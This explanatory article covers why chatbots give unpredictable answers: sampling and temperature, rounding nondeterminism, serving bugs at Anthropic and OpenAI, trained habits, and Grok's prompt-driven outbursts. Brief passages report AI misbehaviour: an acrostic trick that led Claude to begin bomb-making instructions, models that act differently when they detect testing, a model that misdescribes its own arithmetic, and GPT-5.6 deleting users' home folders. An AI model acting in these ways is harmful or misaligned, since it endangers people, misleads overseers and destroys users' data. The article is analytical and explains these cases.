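# Why chatbots behave unpredictably: software faults, trained habits and the limits of guarantees

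## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what "unpredictable" means

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary written language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and predict how it will continue. Engineers train such a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers inside it until its continuations resemble the text that people write and the answers that people want. The trained model can draft a letter, explain a tax form or correct code, but it can also give an answer that even the company that built it did not expect.

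Chatbots can be unpredictable for very different reasons. For about a week from 25 August 2025, some people who asked Claude a question in English could see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to a misconfiguration on the company's servers. OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to rewards in training. The stray characters came from a fault in the systems running the model, whereas the goblins came from the model itself while the systems around it worked as designed.

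### From question to answer

When a user types "What is 36 + 59?", the model receives that line as part of a longer text. The serving software, meaning the code and hardware that run a trained model and deliver its answers, assembles this text. It begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the user usually doesn't see. OpenAI's system prompt for a ChatGPT personality called Nerdy began with "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a line from another system prompt, which told the model inside OpenAI's coding app to avoid mentioning goblins, trolls and pigeons unless the user's query called for them. After the system prompt come both sides of the conversation so far, and then the new question. An explainer from CSET, the Center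 for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that one misleading message can affect answers many turns later. Two people who type the same question may therefore be sending the model quite different texts.

The software then cuts the text into tokens, which are the words or parts of words that the model reads and produces. For example, "unpredictable" might become "un", "predict" and "able". The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token it could produce next. In an invented example, the model might give "95" a probability of 0.97 after "36 + 59 =" and spread the remaining 0.03 over "94", "96" and tens of thousands of other tokens.

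The software then has to pick one token. It could always take the most probable, but according to CSET this often makes longer replies repetitive. Many systems instead sample, drawing the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches one, so "temperature zero" means always choosing the most probable token. Anthropic describes a further step, top-p sampling, in which the software keeps only the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to reach a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards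 the long tail of nonsense.

The chatbot adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. An early draw can greatly affect the rest of the answer, because every later token has to continue from it. For example, a reply that happens to start with "Yes" tends to continue in agreement.

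Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and splits each model across tens of chips or more. Each make of chip needs its own optimisations, so an answer can go wrong on one make even though the model is the same on all of them.

### Where the rules come from

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the developer has it predict each next token in a huge quantity of text. A formula called the loss function measures how bad each prediction was, usually by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. CSET uses the line "to be or not to …" as its example. If the model gave "be" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; if it gave 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "be" slightly more probable and "the" slightly less. Nobody programs in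 the fact that the line comes from *Hamlet*, or the definition of a verb. After enough of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, but it is poor at refusing harmful requests and at working through problems in steps.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answers they approve of more likely. Developers also train the model on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in ability to techniques applied after the initial training. Because trainers at this stage score answers rather than write the rule that produces them, the model can learn any rule that happens to score well, including one that nobody intended.

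Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows part of such a rule for the sum above. Researchers looked inside a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out its last digit, which combined to give 95. No programmer had put either there. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one, as a schoolchild would, so the model's own account is not a reliable guide to the rule. Even on prompts of only tens of words, the researchers needed a few hours to understand what they saw, and they captured only a fraction of the computation. Nobody can routinely trace a chatbot's answer to its cause the way an engineer can trace a pocket calculator's wrong total to the circuit responsible.

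### Four senses of "unpredictable"

People call a chatbot unpredictable when it gives different answers to the same request. Sampling causes this variation by design. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the chance that a 200-token answer uses the most likely token every time is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. This variety is welcome in a birthday poem. The serving software can also add unintended variation. In another of the faults that Anthropic reported in 2025, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

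A second complaint is that trivial changes in wording can change the answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this with questions from two factual and two mathematical test sets. They had a language model write several paraphrases of each question, discarded those too close to the original, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that the two had the same meaning in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the test set. Thirteen models then answered the questions with sampling switched off.

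Average accuracy changed little across wordings, typically by 0 to 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions changed far more. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 38.3 percent of one set of short factual questions right in their original wording, and 38.4 percent when the researchers took its most common result for each question across all the wordings. These scores were nearly equal because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. The original wording earned a different mark from the most common one on 14 percent of the questions, a figure that reached 23 percent across all the models and test sets. On 30 percent of the questions, at least two wordings earned GPT-4.1 different marks. Answers on the factual sets were marked "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which matters less than losing a right one.

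This experiment also shows that a system can be deterministic and still unpredictable. Without random sampling, the same text should produce the same answer, if the serving software permits it, but knowing the answer to one wording did not let anyone predict the answer to the next. Cryptographers design hash functions to behave this way. A given input always produces the same string of characters, but changing one letter produces a string that nobody could have predicted without running the function.

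*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from crude marking, which counts a correct answer as wrong if it arrives in an unexpected form. The team gave Google's Gemma-2 a set of science questions under 12 differently worded instructions. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.28 with mechanical marking, but 0.005 when another language model judged the meaning of the answers. This seems a fair criticism of the earlier, more alarming figures, but it does less to weaken the finding about individual questions. In a sample that people marked by hand, correctness was the same under all 12 instructions for 73 percent of questions and changed at least once for the other 27 percent. That is close to the 30 percent for GPT-4.1, although that study reworded the questions themselves rather than the instructions.

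Newer models are steadier in some respects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions in several ways and recorded how far scores fell under the most damaging alteration of each type. Paraphrasing lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, which the team ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. Typing errors and broken spacing lowered scores more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively.

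*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three styles of instruction. With so few errors under each style, fewer than 3 percent of the questions can have switched between right and wrong from one style to another, so the averages can't conceal much change in individual answers. Faghih and colleagues also found little instability where a model was nearly always right. GPT-4.1 answered 94 percent of their school arithmetic problems correctly, and only 3 percent of those problems showed a mismatch. Wording seems to matter most near the limit of what a model can do, where a user is also least able to check the answer.

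Even when a chatbot's answer is correct, the websites it cites can change when the question is reworded. *Position* (2026), a paper on how websites compete for mention in chatbots' answers, describes a small test with 30 queries. When a query was paraphrased, GPT-5.4 cited a different set of websites in 83 percent of cases, and the older GPT-4o did so in 13 percent. Web search results also change on their own, so the rewording may not explain all of the changes in citations.

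The goblins were unpredictable in a third sense, in that they were a steady habit that had surprised the model's makers. Anthropic's researchers found a clearer case when they studied how Claude completes a rhyming couplet. The model settled on "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it", before it began the second line, although the researchers had set out to show that it picks its rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the concept of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". None of this was erratic. It surprised the researchers because they did not know how the model chose its rhymes until they examined it.

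In the fourth and most serious sense, nobody can say in advance how far the answers might range. A developer may have read a million harmless replies and still not know how the chatbot would respond to an unusual message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of just 20 tokens, so no list of test questions can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude was told to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and act on the result. The model spelled out "BOMB", began to give bomb-making instructions, and refused only after it had finished the sentence.

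Companies face the same difficulty where much more is at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several of them released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in testing weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Computer Weekly quotes the report's judgement that how and why models behave in certain ways "is often difficult to predict, even for developers".

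A system can be unpredictable in one of these senses but not another. A program that picks at random between two approved greetings varies from one request to the next, but its full range of outputs is known. A language model at temperature zero may give the same answer every time to each question anyone has tried, and the full range of its answers may still be unknown.

### Faults, trade-offs and two kinds of limit

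A chatbot's strange answer has at least four possible explanations, but when such an answer makes the news, people tend to ask whether it was a bug or a fundamental limit of the technology.

A fault, or bug, is a departure from what the makers intended, with a cause that someone can find and a repair that removes it. The Thai characters were a fault; Anthropic found the change that caused them and reversed it. A trade-off is unpredictability that the makers could remove by accepting a known drawback. They could switch off sampling and accept duller prose, or they could give up some speed. For example, Anthropic had been using a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but it sometimes returned wrong results, so the company switched to a slightly less efficient exact method.

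Other problems are limits of present methods, things that nobody can yet ensure but that no proof rules out. For example, nobody can yet read off from a model's internal numbers how it will treat an unfamiliar message. A proved limit is something that a theorem rules out under stated assumptions. The classic example in computing is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Because the theorem is about a procedure that works for every program, it doesn't prevent engineers from proving that one particular program stops, which they do regularly.

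"Bug or fundamental limit" omits two possibilities in between, trade-offs and limits of present methods. Someone who mistakes a trade-off for a bug will wait for a fix with no downsides, which is not coming, while treating a limit of present methods as a proved limit excuses developers from working on it.

One episode may also fit more than one category. Once OpenAI had found the reward behind the goblins, it could remove it, as it could a software fault, but it could not foresee what that reward would do, which is a limit of present methods. The kind of surprise also does not reveal the kind of cause. A user who gets two different answers to the same question may be seeing ordinary sampling or a fault in the code for one make of chip, and cannot tell which from the screen.

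### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee is a claim that a chatbot will behave in a specified way, on specified inputs, with at least a specified probability. A company that only calls its chatbot "reliable" has not promised anything definite, because it has not specified any of these. In symbols, a guarantee is the claim that for every input x in a set S, the answer has property B with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

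Weak promises usually leave one of these parts vague. Property B has to be something people can check, and "contains no swear words from this list" is far easier to check than "contains no false statement". The set S may be every possible message or only messages of a familiar kind. A test on ordinary questions supports a claim about the average over similar questions, which is weaker than the formula above because the average success rate can be high even if particular inputs fail every time. The probability also needs a unit, such as failures per answer. At one failure per 1,000 answers, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent answers is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, and a service that gives a million answers a day should expect about 1,000 failures daily.

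Complete guarantees are possible for narrow behaviours. For example, an operator could have the serving software set the probability of every token containing a Thai character to zero before each draw. Then B is "contains no Thai characters", S is every message that anyone could send, and δ is zero. The operator can be sure of this without understanding the model. However, the chatbot could no longer translate "hello" into Thai, and the guarantee depends on the serving software working as its programmers intended, which it failed to do for a few days in August 2025.

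## Faults in the software around the model

The Thai characters came from one of three separate faults in Anthropic's serving software, which overlapped in August and September 2025. In early August, users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic could not at first tell these from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

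All three were ordinary software bugs. A trained model's parameters determine how probable each possible next token should be after any given text. The serving software is wrong if it miscalculates those probabilities or samples from them incorrectly. Engineers can state that standard exactly, even when nobody knows the best answer to the user's question.

### Three faults at once

On 5 August, the software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up those servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens at once, and ordinary, shorter requests got worse answers there. At first, about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way the company spreads work among its servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August,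 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

The 0.8 percent figure understates the problem's effect on users. Programmers send many requests when working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and about 30 percent of those who used it in this period had at least one request go to a wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong. The fault rarely affected customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

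The misconfiguration that caused the foreign characters was on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A technique meant to make the servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context, so code written by the models could also contain obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

### How the most probable token went missing

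The remaining fault involved a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a particular chip. Claude's software calculates next-token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which are rounded to only two or three significant decimal digits. Google's chips are better suited to 32-bit numbers, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have picked out the same token as most probable were then run at different levels of precision, and they sometimes picked out different tokens.

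A simplified, invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.41203. One step rounds this to 0.4121, the nearest value the 16-bit format can hold, and passes it on as the highest score. The next step works in 32 bits and keeps only tokens that reach the highest score. Because 0.41203 is below 0.4121, this step discards the most likely token, and the reply continues with a less likely one.

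Anthropic first noticed in December 2024 that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision and rewrote the code that draws tokens. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The new code went live on 26 August.

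The workaround had been hiding a deeper error in the fast, approximate "top-k" operation that Anthropic then used to find the k most probable tokens. The operation should have made mistakes only among the least probable candidates, where they do little harm. But for some models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. On Google's chips, the error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after top-k, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

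Anthropic confirmed the error in its small Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints that fitted the pattern. Its engineers could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

### Why the tests missed them

Some serving faults are obvious. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering in gibberish. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reproduced a reply that included "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a change meant to improve the service had introduced a bug in the step that picks the numbers standing for tokens; small programs that do the model's arithmetic were giving wrong results on certain arrangements of graphics chips.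 OpenAI announced that it was investigating, reported seven minutes later that it had identified the problem, and declared ChatGPT normal again about seven and a half hours later.

The faults in Anthropic's software lasted for weeks because most of the affected answers looked normal. The company runs benchmarks and safety tests, and tries changes on small groups of users before a full release. However, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a reply may not change the final answer that a benchmark scores. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

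Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, which can miss a fault that affects few answers. If a model usually scores 80 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, misrouting that spoiled its answers to 0.8 percent of them would lower the score by about 0.6 points. Chance alone can move such a score by about a point from one run to the next, so detecting the drop reliably would take tens of thousands of questions. The benchmark would also have to run on the servers that users reach, because a laboratory copy with correct routing would not reproduce the fault. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

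InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a sharper criticism from Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of a single component). The criticism seems fair for the top-k operation, because its correct output, the k highest numbers in a list, is always clear. But an error that depends on batch size and neighbouring operations could easily pass a small check, and no test of a single component would have caught the misrouting.

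Other companies' software has the same weakness. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 resolved bugs in five widely used programs for running language models. About 65 percent of the bugs crashed the program, while 13 percent produced unexpected output. Among those that affected the text, the most common symptom was garbled characters, at 36 percent, followed by meaningless replies. These figures cover only the bugs that somebody noticed. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in serving systems, argues that monitoring is built to detect "loud" failures, such as crashes, and that "silent" ones go unrecorded because the server reports success and passes every routine health check. If so, the share of bugs that affect only the output is probably higher than 13 percent.

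*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent error that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30 percent on a standard test. In one question, a customer orders sandwiches, crisps and cookies. A trusted program running the model calculated a bill of $29. The faulty program, running the same model, listed the same prices but added them as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. A reader would conclude from that reply that the model was bad at arithmetic. The developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that the software was misusing a technique that limits how much of the preceding text some parts of the model use.

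To locate an error, the team runs the same prompt through the suspect program and a trusted one, compares their intermediate numbers, and finds the earliest component after which the numbers keep differing. On a set of real errors, an automated version of this method identified the right component on its first attempt 80 percent of the time. It also found four new errors, which the developers confirmed. The method works only because there are correct intermediate numbers to compare against. Even then, the distinction between correct and faulty software can be unclear, since about 19 percent of the causes in the team's study of 70 resolved errors were rounding, with no mistake in the program's logic.

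People outside a company can look for changes too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to do this by repeatedly requesting a single token from a service and checking whether the probabilities have shifted. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, none in the 19 services run by OpenAI. A customer who detects a shift can't tell from it whether the provider made a mistake or upgraded the service on purpose, but would have grounds to ask.

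### When the software did what someone told it to do

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after another run of complaints, traces them to three changes. Only one of the changes was a clear malfunction, so asking whether the software malfunctioned is no longer enough to sort these cases, as it would have been a year ago.

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so it can look up why it made a change. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued editing code with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds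 of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

Another of the changes worked as Anthropic intended. On 4 March, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Users didn't like the result, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff".

The remaining change was a line in the system prompt that, from 16 April, told Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each did. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and the company took the line out. This is closer to a fault than the change in reasoning was, because Anthropic wanted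 shorter replies but did not knowingly accept worse code to get them. But no component was broken. The model received the instruction intact, and the code got worse because of how the model responded to it.

An assistant can also behave strangely for reasons unrelated to its language model. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its assistant, Olive, had been talking about its mother and her "angry voice". Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026) quotes another exchange in which Olive said its uncle had been born in a certain year and was one of the first fuel cells, then asked for the customer's postcode. Woolworths explained that an employee had written a number of responses about birthdays several years earlier, although they looked like a model inventing a family for itself. An analysis from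 the University of Sydney (2026) suggests that anything resembling a date of birth triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a fixed set of if-then rules.

On that account, Olive's family stories were among its most predictable outputs, since anyone with a copy of the script could have forecast them word for word. They were not a fault either. The rule did what its author meant it to do, and Woolworths removed it because customers objected. However, the company's explanation does not cover one person's report that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person", which a script about birthdays would not obviously produce. Olive also gave wrong prices, which deleting the script would not fix. The same analysis, which Mint carried in full, attributes these to a different weakness. A language model has no access to current prices unless someone connects it to a live database.

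It is harder to say whether a bad instruction counts as a fault when the model follows it, as Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently did in May 2025. On 14 May, Grok began answering innocuous questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3.15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its normal review. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

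If xAI's account is right, the fault was in the company's procedures. Grok presumably did what whoever wrote the instruction wanted, but the company had intended that nobody change the prompt without review. Removing the instruction repaired the fault.

The outburst of July 2025, in which Grok praised Hitler, is less clear. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored "deprecated", or discarded, instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reproduces one of them: "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI also said that the update had exposed Grok to extremist posts by X users. Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises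 Hitler* quotes the company as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

There are good reasons to doubt that last claim. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions only days earlier, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Something close to the supposedly discarded instruction was therefore current policy. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced in Maginative, 2025). His post is hard to reconcile with a cause unrelated to the model.

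The quoted instruction does not mention Hitler, and a chatbot can be blunt without praising him. One could separate the effect of the instructions from that of Grok's training by giving the same instructions and posts to a different model. If that model became rude but never praised Hitler, Grok's training must have contributed the praise. The July episode is best described as a fault combined with a limit of present methods. The fault was the accidental return of old instructions, which xAI could remove. The limit was that nobody could determine beforehand, by examining the model, how Grok would respond to them.

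Outsiders also have trouble identifying bugs because what counts as a bug depends on what the company intended, and they often have only the company's word for that. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (July 2025), released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, American lawmakers asked xAI whether it planned any version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". Without an answer, outsiders could not tell whether such a version was malfunctioning.

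### What a repair proves

When engineers reverse a change and the symptom stops, they have good evidence that the change caused it. The evidence is weaker if they could not reproduce the symptom, as with the compiler error on Sonnet 4. A successful repair also does not show that there was only one fault. In its first notice, quoted at the time by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic described 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 and said it had reversed the update responsible. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, listed two further faults as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, the company found that one of them had also affected another model.

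OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its coding assistant. After weeks of complaints, a team there spent a week testing possible explanations. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small causes, including older hardware that performed slightly worse, but no single large one. They also found a bug that made some replies switch language in mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean, in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. To a user, this would have looked much like the Thai characters in Claude's replies, but this bug was in code that restricts which tokens the model may choose.

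That investigation missed at least one fault. Fitch (2026), a Codex user, traced a severe slowdown to a security change released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The change removed settings that programs need to find their components, so some programs that Codex launched ran far more slowly. OpenAI merged a fix in January 2026, the day after Fitch reported the cause. It was reasonable for a Claude Code user quoted in Fortune (2026) that April to say, "I don't trust that all issues have been resolved".

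Some repairs limit the damage from a model's mistakes without making the mistakes less likely. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most cases involved users who had given Codex full access to their computers with its protections switched off. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder, where personal files are kept. Turning the protections back on can prevent the loss, but the model remains as likely as before to issue the wrong command.

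Anthropic got rid of the Thai characters and the missing tokens by correcting the software around Claude, without needing to change what the model had learned. If a version of Claude would spell out "BOMB" and begin the instructions before the faults appeared, it would still do so after Anthropic fixed them.

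## Why the same question can get different answers

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question when all its software works as intended. A post on John D. Cook's blog describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question, whether a developer who uses OpenAI's models can make them reason for longer. One got the answer "No, it's not possible to do that," while the other got a yes and the name of the OpenAI service to use. Their wording, personal instructions or earlier conversations may have differed, but the answers could have differed even if the model had received identical text.

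### Random draws

Much of this variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The formula has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Only the gaps between scores matter, and a higher temperature shrinks them. Suppose that just three tokens have a realistic chance, with scores of 20, 19 and 17:

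| Temperature | Score 20 | Score 19 | Score 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens from this list before the draw. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens in the table together reach 96.4 percent, so the third drops out and the other two rise to 73.1 and 26.9 percent. The number of tokens kept depends on the text. After "The capital of France is", one token may hold nearly all the probability, while hundreds may remain after "My favourite animal is the".

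Developers accept this randomness partly to keep answers from becoming repetitive. Cohere's developer guide *Temperature* recommends low settings for questions that have a correct answer, but treats repetition as a sign that the temperature may be too low. Randomness also lets a user who dislikes a poem ask again and get a different one. Reinforcement learning needs variety too. A model often attempts the same problem several times during training, and the training algorithm can only reward the better attempts if the attempts differ.

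The drawback of sampling is that it occasionally picks a poor token. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being a poor choice, independently of the others, a 500-token answer contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. For 5,000 tokens, which a model can easily use when it reasons before answering, the probability is over 99 percent. Many poor choices do little harm, such as adding a clumsy adjective. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.999 would remove the poor tokens if they made up the least probable 0.1 percent, but it could still pick a wrong date to which the model gives a 20 percent probability.

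Sampling alone does not make an answer unrepeatable. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a sampled answer is therefore reproducible if the model, the text, the settings, the seed and the arithmetic all stay the same. On a busy server, the arithmetic usually changes from one run to the next.

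### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Because of how computers round numbers, the same text can produce different answers even with the temperature at zero, when there is no random draw. Cohere's guide wrongly says that the answer will be the same every time at this setting.

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals when shuffled and added 10,000 times.

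The software that runs language models almost always combines parallel results in a fixed order, so the timing of parallel calculations on the chip can rarely explain why a server adds the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab tested the timing explanation by running one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and every result was identical to the last bit. The explanation is still common, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it.

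The order of the additions changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can work through one request's sums from beginning to end. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and adds up the partial totals afterwards. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can change a user's answer, although nothing in their messages leaks into it. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again, the server would give the same answers, but no individual user can arrange that.

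These rounding differences are tiny, and most have no effect because the leading token is well ahead. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Many models calculate in bf16, a 16-bit format that can only hold values 0.125 apart near 20. If two tokens score 20.07 and 20.05 before rounding, the scores become 20.125 and 20, and the first token wins. In a different batch, the sums might come out at 20.06 and 20.07. The first score then rounds down to 20, the second rounds up to 20.125, and the second token wins. Both orders of addition are legitimate ways to calculate the sum, so this is not a mistake like the top-k compiler error in Claude's software.

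Yuan and colleagues recorded a flip like this in a real model. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run, each had about 46.6 percent, and the model wrote "have". By the temperature formula, the probabilities in the first run correspond to a score gap of 0.125, which is one bf16 step for scores near 20.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batching changes a model's top choice. They ran a small model on each text alone and in a batch of 32, then compared its top choices at 32,640 points. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, 320 choices changed, or about 1 percent. With 32-bit numbers, whose steps are 65,536 times finer, none did. In a similar test with another 16-bit format, every change occurred where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart.

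One flipped token can redirect the rest of an answer, just as an early random draw can. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by thousands of tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both variations disappeared. The 9-point figure sounds worse than it is because the set has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

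### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which Alibaba had released for anyone to run. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

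All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since Queens is part of New York City, neither version is wrong. Later splits produced the rest of the 80 variants.

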